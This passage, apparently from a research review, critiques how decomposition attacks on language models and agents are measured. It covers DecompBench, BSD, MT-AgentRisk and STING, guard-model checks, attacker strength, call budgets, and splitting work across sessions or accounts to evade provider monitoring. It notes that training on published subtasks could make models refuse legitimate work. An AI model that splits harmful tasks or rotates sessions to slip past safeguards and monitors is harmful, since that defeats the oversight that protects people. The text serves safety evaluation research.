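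The 97% figure is only as informative as the guards are good at flagging harmful subtasks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 subtasks are harmful, and a guard approves 99% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones. It would label 972 benign, about the same share as in DecompBench, even though a fifth are harmful. These numbers are hypothetical, but real guards may also miss a lot. On MT-AgentRisk, the guardrail system LlamaFirewall lowered attack success by only 3%.

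A guard that reads one subtask at a time should approve the subtasks of a good decomposition, because they contain nothing harmful to flag. But a weak guard might approve harmful subtasks too, so approval alone doesn't show that the subtasks are harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues could test the same guards on steps taken directly from DecompBench's graphs, with the harmful details filled in, and count how many the guards flag. If they caught nearly all of these, their approval of the other 1,522 subtasks would be much stronger evidence that those subtasks are harmless.

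The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look. Two people who each labeled a random 97% of subtasks benign would agree on about 94% of all subtasks by chance, and agreement with Llama Guard was hardly higher than that.

The annotator's own labels are better evidence. The annotator disagreed with Qwen3Guard on only 2 of the 150 subtasks, and Qwen3Guard would flag about five in a sample of that size. The annotator therefore judged at most about seven (5%) to be harmful, which makes the hypothetical case of 200 harmful subtasks in 1,000 very unlikely. But these labels come from one person, and we don't know how often a second annotator would agree.

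An average over subtasks also doesn't show how many tasks fail the criterion, since a task fails if even one of its subtasks is harmful. Llama Guard flagged about 41 subtasks and Qwen3Guard about 53. If each flagged subtask belonged to a different task, about 16% of the 253 tasks would fail by Llama Guard's labels and about 21% by Qwen3Guard's. The share would be smaller if some tasks had several flagged subtasks. Evaluators could report the share of tasks with at least one flagged subtask, and give attack results with and without those tasks.

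Guards also read only the text of an instruction, so they can miss a subtask that sounds routine but has a harmful effect because of what earlier subtasks have set up. Whether such a subtask counts as harmless in isolation depends on whether it is judged by its wording alone or also by the state of the workplace when the agent acts.

### DecompBench against MT-AgentRisk

Kothamasu and colleagues ran three agents, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, on both benchmarks. The agents refused 7% to 24% of the split tasks in MT-AgentRisk, but only 2% to 6% of those in DecompBench. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that DecompBench's subtasks may be more benign, possibly because of the benchmark's design.

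The comparison can't show this, because the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways:

- All 365 MT-AgentRisk tasks went into it, including the 69.6% that don't divide the harmful task at all. The comparison is thus mostly between decompositions and another kind of attack.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the turns for MT-AgentRisk and GPT-4o wrote the subtasks for DecompBench, under different instructions. A gap in refusals could come from either the tasks or the writer.
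- MT-AgentRisk puts its turns in one conversation, so an agent can refuse at the third turn because of what it read in the first two. DecompBench clears the history before every subtask, and its agents lack that information.
- The MT-AgentRisk figures come from a single run per agent, while those for DecompBench average three.

One difference, however, should have raised DecompBench's refusal rate. It has about twice as many subtasks per task, and refusing any subtask counts as refusing the task. Its agents still refused less often, which makes it more likely that its individual subtasks do provoke fewer refusals. This comparison can't show whether the graphs, the rewriting or the cleared history is responsible.

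The original tasks differ as well. Asked directly, the three agents refused only 20% to 55% of the MT-AgentRisk tasks and completed about 30%, so many of these tasks fail Brown and colleagues' refusal condition. The problem comes at least partly from the source, OpenAgentSafety. Kothamasu and colleagues picked out its 99 tasks where the user has malicious intentions, and the same agents refused only 11% to 29% of them. Kothamasu and colleagues take DecompBench's higher refusal rates as a sign that its tasks are more harmful. The rates are fairly good evidence that the tasks are more *recognizably* harmful, which is what matters for a refusal test.

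A better experiment would split each benchmark's tasks with both methods. GPT-4o would split the MT-AgentRisk tasks using DecompBench's instructions, Claude would rewrite the DecompBench tasks using MT-AgentRisk's instructions, and all four sets of tasks would run with the same rule about conversation history. If DecompBench's tasks still drew fewer refusals whichever model split them, that would support designing tasks to be decomposed. If the lower refusal rate depended on the splitter instead, the 101 hand-drawn graphs would have contributed little to it.

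### Can a dual-use request be harmless on its own?

All these checks assume that each request is either harmless or harmful by itself. Many requests are dual-use, meaning that they serve both innocent and harmful purposes, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. For example, anyone might ask "What is the capital of Norway?", while "Capital of Norway, four letters" almost certainly comes from someone doing a crossword, and "14 across in today's puzzle" is part of the forbidden solution.

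Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a set of subtasks that together achieve a harmful goal, though none achieves it alone. This definition is precise, but it allows subtasks that are harmful in themselves. For example, stealing a key in order to rob a house would count as a subtask, because the theft alone doesn't rob the house. To account for such cases when they score monitors, Pramod and colleagues look for both the first concretely harmful action and the point where the agent commits to the goal.

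Another approach lets classifiers decide. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, study office systems in which one model, the orchestrator, receives a request, plans the subtasks and passes them to other agents. The user sends a single routine-sounding request, and the system does the splitting. For a plan *P*, they define the Fragmentation Score as

*FS*(*P*) = 1 − max *f*(*T*),

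where the maximum runs over every subtask *T* in the plan and every classifier *f* that counts toward the score. If the worst rating among three subtasks is 0.4, the score is 0.6. When the classifiers block anything rated *τ* or higher, a plan gets through exactly when its score is above 1 − *τ*. With a threshold of 0.5, the plan in this example would pass.

The maximum suits the purpose better than DecompBench's average, because one openly harmful subtask is enough to lower the score. Ahad and colleagues tested 14 scenarios from finance, security and human resources, each with three subtasks, and all scored a perfect 1.0.

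The score depends on the choice of classifiers, and only two counted toward it, an early version of Llama Guard and a small moderation model. WildGuard, which didn't count, flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks. It never flagged the last of a plan's three subtasks, so the 16 must come from at least eight of the 14 plans. If it had counted, most of the perfect scores would have disappeared. But its flags aren't good evidence of harm, since it also flagged 7 of 24 subtasks from harmless comparison plans.

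In a further test, Ahad and colleagues found stronger evidence against the idea that the subtasks were harmless. They used a small language model to check each plan for single steps that violated company policy, and it found such a step in all 14 scenarios. When the model rated subtasks alone, at least one subtask in 12 of the scenarios scored 4 out of 5, the score that counts as a violation for a whole plan. The model is too strict, because it also flagged 36% of requests that the researchers had designed to comply with policy. Still, Ahad and colleagues conclude that the problem is visible in single steps in every scenario.

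That is in tension with their theorem that no better classifier of single subtasks can close the gap. The proof assumes that each subtask is safe, and the evidence for this is that two classifiers didn't flag any. A perfect Fragmentation Score shows that a plan gets past particular filters, which is useful to know about a deployed system that relies on them, but passing those filters doesn't make a subtask harmless.

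Comparing attack subtasks with ordinary ones might be more useful than defining "harmless". An evaluator could mix subtasks from harmful and benign sequences and ask raters to tell them apart. If careful raters did no better than chance, no safeguard that reads one request at a time could be expected to do much better. DecomposedHarm would suit this test because it has nearly equal numbers of harmful and benign sequences. WildGuard's flags amount to a small version of the test. It flagged 38% of attack subtasks and 29% of harmless ones, which suggests that it can hardly tell the two apart, though stronger raters might do better.

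Raters could also grade subtasks on a scale instead of answering yes or no. *Exploiting Task-Level Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks at varying levels of risk. An evaluator who graded subtasks similarly could report how attack success changes as the subtasks become more suspicious. If an attack works only with subtasks near the suspicious end of the scale, better single-request filters might stop it.

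### Repeatable scripts or fresh splits

With a fixed script, every target receives the same prompts, so if one agent completes more tasks than another, the difference can't come from how the tasks were split. Evaluators can also repeat the test on later models, and people only have to check the subtasks once.

A scripted attack can't use the target's earlier answers to ask better questions, or try again when the target misunderstands. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which uses attackers that change tactics during a conversation, notes that the sequences in MT-AgentRisk are predetermined and involve no replanning after a response. A low score on a script could therefore mean that the target resists decomposition or only that the task was split poorly.

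*Helpful to a Fault* describes a system that makes a plan and adapts each request to the agent's replies. On scenarios from AgentHarm, it got agents to complete substantially more illicit tasks than single prompts or other multi-turn methods did. The system also gives its simulated user a harmless persona, so adaptation is not the only possible cause. But the result fits the experts' success on MT-AgentRisk tasks and suggests that scripted attacks achieve less than a determined attacker could.

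Splitting tasks anew for each target makes scores harder to interpret. Each target receives different subtasks, some better than others, so a difference between two targets' scores may come from the splits. Nobody can check the subtasks for harmlessness before the run, since they don't exist yet. The results also depend on the model that writes the subtasks, and once its provider withdraws that model, nobody can repeat the test exactly.

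One problem with published scripts is that developers can train on them. A model could learn to refuse DecompBench's 1,522 subtasks and score very well without resisting any other split of the same tasks. If those subtasks are harmless, the model would also have learned to refuse legitimate work. Kothamasu and colleagues plan to restrict access to the dataset, which would reduce this risk, as restricted access does for BSD.

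An evaluator can get some of both by generating several splits of each task, checking them all and then freezing them. The spread between splits would show how much a score depends on which split the decomposer happened to produce. The main obstacle is time. One pass of a single model through DecompBench's split tasks takes about 36 hours, because the tasks share services and can't run in parallel, so five splits of every task would take more than a week per model. Running the extra splits on a random sample of tasks would take less time and still give an estimate of the spread. A smaller set of adaptive attacks, with people checking the subtasks afterwards, could then show how much less effective the frozen splits are than an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

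## How strong the simulated attacker is

A misuse rate depends on both how much the target model gives away and how skilled the simulated attacker is. Suppose the newspaper's chatbot answers only twelve crossword questions per reader. A good solver asks for the long answers that cross many others and works out the rest from their letters, while a poor solver asks for twelve short ones and gets stuck. An evaluator who used only the poor solver would underestimate how much of the puzzle the chatbot gives away.

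Simulated attackers differ in how skilled the decomposer and composer are, how many subtasks they use, how many calls they may make to the target, and whether they adapt to its replies. The table compares the attackers in BSD and DecompBench with STING, the automated attacker in *Helpful to a Fault*.

| | BSD | DecompBench | STING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | Qwen2.5-7B, with or without extra training | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
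| Composer | Qwen2.5-7B | None, because the changes combine in the workplace | None, for the same reason |
| Subtasks per task | Up to 12 | 3 to 9 | About 3 |
| Calls to the target | 12 per task | Each subtask once | Up to 10 plans of 10 turns |
| Adapts to replies | No | No | Yes |

Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, used a single safeguarded model for the whole attack. It split the question, answered the pieces and combined the answers, with different instructions for each role. They wanted to rule out an unsafeguarded model as the explanation for the attack's success. On 520 openly harmful requests, their method succeeded 95.4% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 9.0% for direct requests. But the model sees the whole harmful question when it splits it, and again when it combines the answers. A model with good safeguards could refuse at either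 point, so the result depends as much on how the model handles openly harmful requests as on how it handles harmless-looking subtasks. The six models tested were also small or old, even for 2025.

### Seven targets at twelve calls per task

Brown and colleagues compared two decomposition attacks with four jailbreaks on BSD's fifty biology questions, allowing each attack up to twelve calls to the target per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. For each target, it includes only the most successful of the four jailbreaks.

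| Target model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition with trained decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
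| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Decomposition did far better than the jailbreaks against GPT-5. Three of the jailbreaks scored between 13.0% and 18.7%, and the fourth did no better than the direct request. Against the other six targets, the best jailbreak beat decomposition when the decomposer was untrained. With a trained decomposer, decomposition clearly beat the best jailbreak on o3 and was ahead by less than two questions on GPT-4o.

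Brown and colleagues also claim the best result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their table shows a tie with Adversarial Reasoning, a jailbreak run in three rounds of four prompts. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a jailbreak had the best result.

Picking the best of four jailbreaks after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well jailbreaks work, because an attacker has to choose one in advance. An attacker who chose Crescendo, the multi-turn jailbreak, would have scored only 20.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

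The decomposers in the last two columns of the table differ in training, and the trained one also wrote more subtasks. The paper attributes the trained decomposer's extra 5.3 points on GPT-5 to the training, but the gain could come from better subtasks or simply from more of them.

A more skilled attacker could probably do even better, because the targets left many subtasks unanswered. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the subtasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. In a separate experiment on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, Brown and colleagues added a jailbreak for the subtasks that the model refused. The model then answered every subtask, and the misuse rate rose from 84% to 87%. Llama's rate had little room to rise, so the gain could be larger on GPT-5.

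### What the two controls rule out

Splitting a question might help the weak model simply by making it think for longer. To check this, Brown and colleagues ran the attack without a strong target. In the runs mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-7B did everything itself and scored about 30%, not much better than guessing. They then had the trained decomposer write the subtasks, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B still answered them and chose the option. With three, six or nine subtasks, the score stayed within one question of the untrained version's. The training therefore doesn't seem to have taught the decomposer any biology, and it helped only when a strong model answered the subtasks.

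The other control is the earlier result that splitting WMDP questions lowered accuracy. If splitting helped reasoning in general, it should have raised accuracy. Accuracy probably fell because the weak model, here Mixtral-8x22B, writes the final answer to a split question using only the replies to its subtasks, whereas asking the target, GPT-4.1, directly gives the attacker GPT-4.1's own answer.

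Splitting therefore has a drawback, and is worthwhile only when the target would otherwise refuse. This fits the results for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models answer most BSD questions directly, and on both, the two decomposition attacks scored below all four jailbreaks.

Neither control shows whether the decomposer or the composer limits the attack. An evaluator could find out by replacing each in turn with a strong helpful-only model. If a better composer raised the score a lot, then the target's answers already contained most of what the attacker needed, and the weaker composer had failed to use it.

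### Whether more subtasks help

Brown and colleagues also varied the number of subtasks, with Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the target. Accuracy on BSD rose with more subtasks. Splitting a task more finely can bring in more information, and it may also make each subtask look more innocent. In Llama-3-8B's internal representations, prompts from finer splits lay closer to ordinary WMDP questions.

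GPT-4.1 is an odd target for this experiment, which relies on the assumption that a direct request gets no answer. BSD's answer key consists of answers that a group of models agreed on, and GPT-4.1 was one of those models, so it had already answered all of these questions. The rise shows that more subtasks extract more information from a fairly cooperative model. A stricter model might refuse more of the subtasks.

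As the previous section mentioned, DecompBench showed no consistent trend with the number of subtasks, and this was true for all seven agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested. But only one task had three subtasks and only one had nine. Tasks that need more subtasks are probably harder to begin with, which could hide a benefit from finer splitting.

The two results may also differ because the tasks do. In a multiple-choice question, the subtasks overlap, and the composer can often manage without one of the replies. An agent usually has to get every step right. If it completes each step with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it completes three steps in a row 86% of the time and nine steps only 63% of the time. Splitting a task more finely may therefore reduce refusals but increase failures. This effect can't fully explain the difference, because Xu Li and colleagues' agents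 completed more tasks when the same task took more turns, perhaps because smaller steps are easier as well as less suspicious.

To isolate the effect of the number of subtasks, an evaluator would split the same tasks into three, six and nine subtasks and keep the number of calls constant. Otherwise, when each subtask takes one call, an attack with nine subtasks makes three times as many calls as an attack with three. Asking each question three times in the three-subtask attack would show how much of the gain from using nine subtasks comes from the extra calls.

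### Call budgets and repeated attempts

Limiting every attack to twelve calls may favor some methods over others. Brown and colleagues had to scale down the jailbreaks to fit this limit. PAIR, which its inventors presented as a jailbreak in twenty queries, ran as six parallel attempts of two rounds each. Another method used twelve prompt endings that a different model had written in advance, and it produced no gain on GPT-5 or GPT-4o. The jailbreaks were also designed for open-ended requests rather than multiple-choice questions. The comparison is informative about attackers with very few calls, but it doesn't show which method would work best with a hundred.

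A jailbreak attacker uses each call to retry the whole question, while a decomposition attacker uses it to ask about a different piece. Extra calls would probably help the jailbreak attacker for longer, because the decomposition attacker eventually runs out of useful questions. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reports that attack success rose with the number of calls to the target. At the same budget, an attacker that used the target's replies did better than one that made independent attempts. Those tests did not involve decomposition, but there is no obvious reason feedback would help decomposition attacks less.

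The success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. Imagine an attack that succeeds on 10% of tasks when tried once. If every task has the same 10% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of twelve attempts will succeed on

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

of the tasks. If a tenth of the tasks always succeed and the rest never do, twelve attempts still give 10%. An evaluator therefore has to run the repeated attempts and can't calculate the result from a single run.

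Published attack success rates often mix results from single attempts with results from the best of many attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, a comparison nobody would use to judge the new treatment.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. If an agent deletes a database on the seventh attempt, the first six failures don't matter. But an attacker who gets several different answers to a technical question still has to decide which one is right, so counting the question as solved when any answer is correct would overstate how well the attack works.

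### An attacker that adapts

In STING (Sequential Testing of Illicit N-step Goal execution), Gemini 3 Pro writes a plan for each harmful task that gives the simulated user a harmless identity and divides the task into steps. Qwen3-Next then carries out the plan in conversation with the target. After each reply, one judging model checks whether the target refused, and if it did not, a second checks whether the step is complete. The attacker uses this feedback to try again or move on. It can try up to ten plans of up to ten turns each, and it stops as soon as one succeeds.

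Digital Trends reported that researchers from the Swiss university EPFL and elsewhere tested 176 harmful scenarios. According to *Helpful to a Fault*, these are 44 harmful behaviors from AgentHarm, each worded in four ways, so they provide less evidence than 176 unrelated scenarios would.

The table shows AgentHarm scores, which reflect how many of a task's hand-written checks the agent satisfied. For STING, the score is the highest that any plan achieved.

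| Target model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

The scores of three targets roughly doubled. The score also gives credit for partly completed tasks, so this doesn't necessarily mean the models were twice as likely to complete a harmful task, which is how Digital Trends described it.

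Some of the increase must come from repeated attempts, since the single prompt was tried once and STING could send up to a hundred messages. When STING uses five plans instead of ten, its margins of error for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash overlap with those for the single prompt. A fairer baseline would give the attacker ten differently worded versions of the direct request and keep the best result.

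An attack that adapts to the target's replies isn't necessarily strong. The researchers also tested X-Teaming, an adaptive method built for chatbots, with five plans, and it scored below the single prompt on all five targets. An evaluator who had used only X-Teaming would have concluded that these agents are safer over several turns than in one.

To find out which parts of STING matter, the researchers replaced its models with weaker ones, with Qwen3-Next as the target. Weaker judges and a weaker conversational attacker made almost no difference. When they also replaced the planner, Gemini 3 Pro, with Qwen3.5-27B, the average score over three languages fell from about 70 to 58.8. The two planners wrote nearly the same number of steps per plan, 3.4 and 3.2 on average, but Gemini's steps overlapped less. The two steps used entirely different tools in 57.6% of the pairs of steps from Gemini's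 plans, compared with 46.0% for the weaker planner. This compares only two planners, but it suggests that how well the planner splits the task can matter a lot even when the number of subtasks hardly changes.

The attacker's knowledge of the system also has some effect. Half of the prompts name the tools the task requires, which approximates an attacker familiar with the agent's set-up. Scores on these prompts were 8.5% higher on average.

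STING's results across languages show how easily the effect of extra attempts can be mistaken for a different kind of vulnerability. Digital Trends reported that success jumped when the attacker switched languages midway through an attack, but the corresponding figures in *Helpful to a Fault* come from complete attacks in each of seven languages, with a task counted as successful if the attack succeeded in any of them. For GPT-5.1, the success rate was 44.3% in English, 52.8% in the most successful language and 77.3% in at least one of the seven. An attacker who tries all seven languages also gets seven times as many attempts. Only a comparison with seven runs in English could show how much the languages themselves contributed.

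*Helpful to a Fault* proposes reporting success as a function of the budget. Let *Dis*(*s*) be the share of tasks on which one of the first *s* plans succeeds. Adding up these shares over all allowed budgets gives a single number, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

*RMJD*(*S*) = *Dis*(1) + *Dis*(2) + … + *Dis*(*S*).

For example, an attacker might succeed on half of the tasks within ten plans against each of two targets. If every success against the first target comes on the first plan, its RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If every success against the second comes on the tenth plan, its RMJD is 0.5. The final success rate is the same, but each success against the second target takes ten times as many plans. RMJD counts plans rather than calls, so it treats a three-turn plan the same as a ten-turn plan.

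### Novices and experts

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak helpful-only model can serve as a cheap but imperfect stand-in for a non-expert. They did not test this with people, and the resemblance is loose. A small model is trained on a wide range of text and can keep generating subtasks without tiring, so it may write better questions than a beginner would. But a beginner can look things up, ask a friend, or notice that an answer makes no sense and try again the next day. BSD's attacker can't revise its subtasks in response to bad answers, because it writes them all before it sees any replies.

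DecompBench's simulated attacker uses GPT-4o, which writes competent subtasks and has a description of the workplace that an outsider might lack. But the attacker follows a script and can't correct a step that went wrong.

The professional attackers' results on MT-AgentRisk suggest that experts can probably do considerably more than these simulations. Beginners may be catching up, because they can have a capable model split up a task for them, as the operators of the espionage campaign partly did with Claude.

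A simulated attacker's strength relative to its targets also changes over time. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models jailbreak success as a function of the gap between the attacker's and target's scores on a general exam. If decomposition follows a similar pattern, an evaluator who keeps the same attacker for years could see newer targets score better without any improvement in their safeguards, while real attackers would have upgraded to stronger models.

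Researchers could compare simulated attackers with real people without using dangerous material by instructing a model to refuse harmless but difficult tasks, such as completing a crossword. Beginners, specialists and automated attackers would then attempt the same tasks with the same number of calls to that model. If a weak model's results as an attacker were close to the beginners', its score on BSD would be easier to interpret.

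### Why a fixed script gives a lower bound

Let *r*(*a*) be the misuse rate of attack *a*, and let *V*(*B*) be the highest rate that any attack can reach with a budget of *B* calls. For a script *a*₀ that stays within the budget,

*r*(*a*₀) ≤ *V*(*B*),

because an attacker could always run the script and might find something better. A high score on a fixed script is therefore strong evidence that the target is vulnerable. A low score is weak evidence of safety, since the next attacker may split the tasks more skillfully or respond to refusals.

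The bound applies to the best possible attacker, and a beginner may do worse than the script. It also assumes the successes are real. If scoring credits wrong answers or unfinished tasks, the measured rate can exceed what any attacker could get. A provider that bans suspicious accounts could also stop an attack that runs uninterrupted in a test.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only if the evaluator specifies what counts as success, which range of goals the test covers and under what conditions the attacker works. For a decomposition attack, the conditions should include:

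- the models that act as decomposer and composer, any extra training they received, and what they know about the target's environment
- the number of subtasks, and whether it varies for the same task
- the total number of calls to the target, including retries, and how the evaluator chooses among several results
- the feedback that reaches the attacker, from nothing at all to the target's replies and a judge's verdict on each one
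- the results of a direct request with the same number of attempts.

Evaluators should also report results for more than one attacker, because changing the attacker can reverse the ranking of targets. Under Adversarial Reasoning, GPT-5 looks much safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a misuse rate of 18.7% compared to 46.7%. Under decomposition with the trained decomposer, GPT-5's rate is 50.6% and Claude's is 46.0%.

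## One conversation, many sessions or many accounts

An evaluator also has to decide how to send the subtasks to the target model. They can all go in one conversation, or each can start a new session. Separate sessions can use one account or several, and an attacker can spread them over several companies' models. These choices determine how much of the attack each model and its provider can see.

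| Design | What the target model sees | What the provider can see | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subtasks in one conversation | Earlier subtasks and its own answers | The whole conversation | MT-AgentRisk, DecomposedHarm |
| A new session for each subtask, with nothing linking them | The current subtask | One session at a time | DecompBench |
| Separate sessions under one account | The current subtask | All the sessions, if it links them by account | BSD |
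| Separate accounts or providers | The current subtask | Each account's sessions, perhaps with no sign that they belong together | None of these four directly |

Kothamasu and colleagues clear the history between DecompBench's subtasks to simulate attackers who use a different account for each one. The results would be the same if all the subtasks came from one account, because the test doesn't use account information. BSD's attacker also sends each question independently, but Brown and colleagues let the defender group the questions by user, so that a monitor can judge them together.

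If each subtask has its own session, the target model receives the same input however many accounts the attacker uses, so its refusal rate can't depend on the number of accounts. The number matters only if something outside the conversation uses it, such as a monitor or a memory feature that carries notes from one chat to the next. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, excluded memory features from their experiments because sessions would no longer be independent. They point out that a provider could search memory for signs of misuse, but an attacker who compromised it would gain storage that lasts between sessions. A test report should therefore state whether memory was on.

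### What a low refusal rate means

A chatbot that answers all thirty clues in one conversation has missed plenty of evidence that the user is solving a crossword. It does nothing wrong if it answers them in thirty separate sessions, because it should answer each clue when asked alone.

Tests with separate sessions are therefore likely to show low refusal rates. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues split each of 600 harmful goals into five subquestions and put them to eight models one at a time. On average, the models refused 3.2% of the subquestions outright and another 7.2% in part.

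In DecompBench, six of the seven agents refused between 5.5% and 16.6% of the split tasks. A task counts as refused if the agent refuses any of its subtasks, and each task has about six, so the agents refused roughly 1% to 3% of subtasks if refusals were spread evenly. The guard models flagged about 3% of the same subtasks as harmful. The agents therefore refused subtasks about as often as a filter that reads one subtask at a time flagged them. The instructions gave the agents little information beyond what each subtask showed on its own.

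In a one-conversation test, the refusal rate also reflects whether the model notices where the subtasks are leading. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, found that earlier turns can make models more cautious. They took 75 cybersecurity questions from a public forum, split equally between benign, ambiguous and high-risk. They gave eight models each question both directly and in a prepared dialogue that included the original request, worked through it in steps and then asked for another version. Compliance fell from 74.2% when the question was asked directly to 57.2% in the dialogue. Six of the models complied less often in the dialogue, while GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol complied more often. Of the answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant.

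These dialogues contained the whole request, so they were not decomposition attacks. Compliance with the benign questions also fell, from 199 of 200 answers to 180, so some of the drop must be due to general caution. On MT-AgentRisk, which also uses one conversation, spreading tasks over several turns made agents more likely to complete them. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, but one likely reason for the opposite results is that MT-AgentRisk's rewrites are meant to hide the harmful goal. A one-conversation score therefore depends heavily on how much the early turns reveal about that goal.

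Whether a model complies can also depend on its first answers. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues placed invented conversations before 50 ambiguous requests. The models complied 81.0% of the time when the conversation showed the assistant accepting the same request, 57.8% when it showed a refusal, and 75.3% when there was no earlier conversation. An early refusal may therefore make the model refuse later subtasks that it would otherwise have done. Counting every refused subtask would then treat the effects of one refusal as several separate refusals, so it is better to record where the first refusal occurs. A real attacker could also abandon the conversation at that point and start another, which a one-conversation script does not allow.

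### Files and databases carry the work forward

For agents, a new session doesn't remove everything from earlier ones. DecompBench clears the conversation between subtasks but resets the simulated workplace only before the next task, so the files, database rows and messages from one subtask are still there for the next.

Suppose a user has an agent write each crossword answer into a shared file, using a new session for each clue. An agent that opens the file in the twentieth session has no memory of the earlier sessions, but it can see the nineteen answers they produced. If it refuses, it may be because of those answers rather than the new clue. An evaluator could check this by giving the agent the same clue with a neutral file in place of the real one.

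Harmful instructions can also persist in this way. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks designed so that one of an agent's add-on skills leaves material in a file for another to use in a later session. The attacks reached their objective in 64.7% of runs and followed the full intended chain from one session to the next in 50.2%. These results show that clearing a conversation is not enough to make two sessions independent. The rates don't measure decomposition attacks, though, because the attack comes through the skills while the agent is doing a legitimate job for its user.

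*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) gives coding agents sets of three routine-looking engineering tickets that together introduce a security hole into a web application. Each ticket starts a new session, in which the agent has the current code but no memory of the earlier tickets. Across 199 sets, nine agents produced a working security hole in 53% to 86% of cases and refused only twice in total.

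Isak and Dressman distinguish attacks of this kind from attacks that extract information. In MOSAIC-Bench, the harm ends up in code that the defender controls, so a reviewer can inspect all the changes together. When an attacker collects answers, as in BSD, only the attacker has the combined result.

This difference complicates DecompBench's simulation of separate accounts. The model's provider may see no connection between the accounts, but they all have to act on the same workplace, whose logs could contain the whole sequence. A test based only on the conversations would miss this evidence.

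### Can the provider link the requests?

Brown and colleagues' defense assumes that the provider can trace all of an attacker's queries to one user, even across sessions. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but argue that this is costly because each new account may need its own payment or verification method. Rotation may also create unusual patterns that the provider can detect, and providers could in future use the identity checks that banks already perform.

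They also cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, partly by banning the accounts involved. This shows that providers can act against accounts. It is weaker evidence that accounts are easy to link because, as Brown and colleagues note, Anthropic did not say how the attackers had spread their activity across identities.

Kothamasu and colleagues object that attackers might create several accounts or use different models for different subtasks. If the models belong to different companies, each company would see only part of the attack, even with strict identity checks, unless the companies shared information. Liao and colleagues add that defenses typically assume the monitor can still see the relevant history, although a user may start a new chat or switch to another interface. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, find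 that monitoring has serious limits when the provider can't link an attacker's requests.

Both sides could be right, because Brown and colleagues address how hard it is for an attacker to keep accounts from being linked, and Sun and colleagues address what happens when an attacker succeeds. The difficulty depends on the provider. If the provider asks only for an email address, an attacker can open thirty accounts in an afternoon. If every account needs a paid subscription and a different bank card, hardly anyone will do so for a minor gain, though a state-sponsored group might for an intrusion.

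Isak and Dressman also group sessions by user ID and assume that the attacker uses only one. They suggest testing signals that are harder to change from one account to the next, such as payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses. These would make linking more reliable, but households and offices share devices and connections, so a monitor could combine requests from different people.

Evaluators can report useful results without settling this dispute if they treat the number of accounts as part of the attacker's budget, like the number of calls to the target. With results for one, two, five and ten accounts, each provider could look up the result for the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly open under its sign-up rules.

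### The same subtasks under different session rules

Comparing MT-AgentRisk with DecompBench can't show how much the session rule matters, because the two differ in too many other ways. Measuring its effect requires running the same subtasks under both rules, which at least three studies from 2026 have done.

Isak and Dressman's experiment is the most direct. They chose two harmful goals, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon, and an expert split each into subtasks. They gave the subtasks to nine models under three session rules, either all in a single prompt, one after another in the same conversation, or each in a new session. If a subtask needed the output of an earlier one, the new session included that output but none of the earlier conversation. They ran each combination of model, goal and session rule 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all, and counted a run as a success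 if it earned at least half the points on a checklist.

The average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Moving from one conversation to separate sessions added 11.4 points, more than the 7.3 points added by spreading the prompt over several turns. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, as one would expect if the attack was harder to detect. Results varied widely between models, and neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5.4 showed a meaningful rise.

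The experiment used only two goals, which is too few to estimate how large the effect would be on other tasks. Extra attempts may also explain some of the increase. In the separate sessions, a simulated user kept talking to the assistant until it had finished the subtask, and the other two conditions may have allowed fewer messages per subtask.

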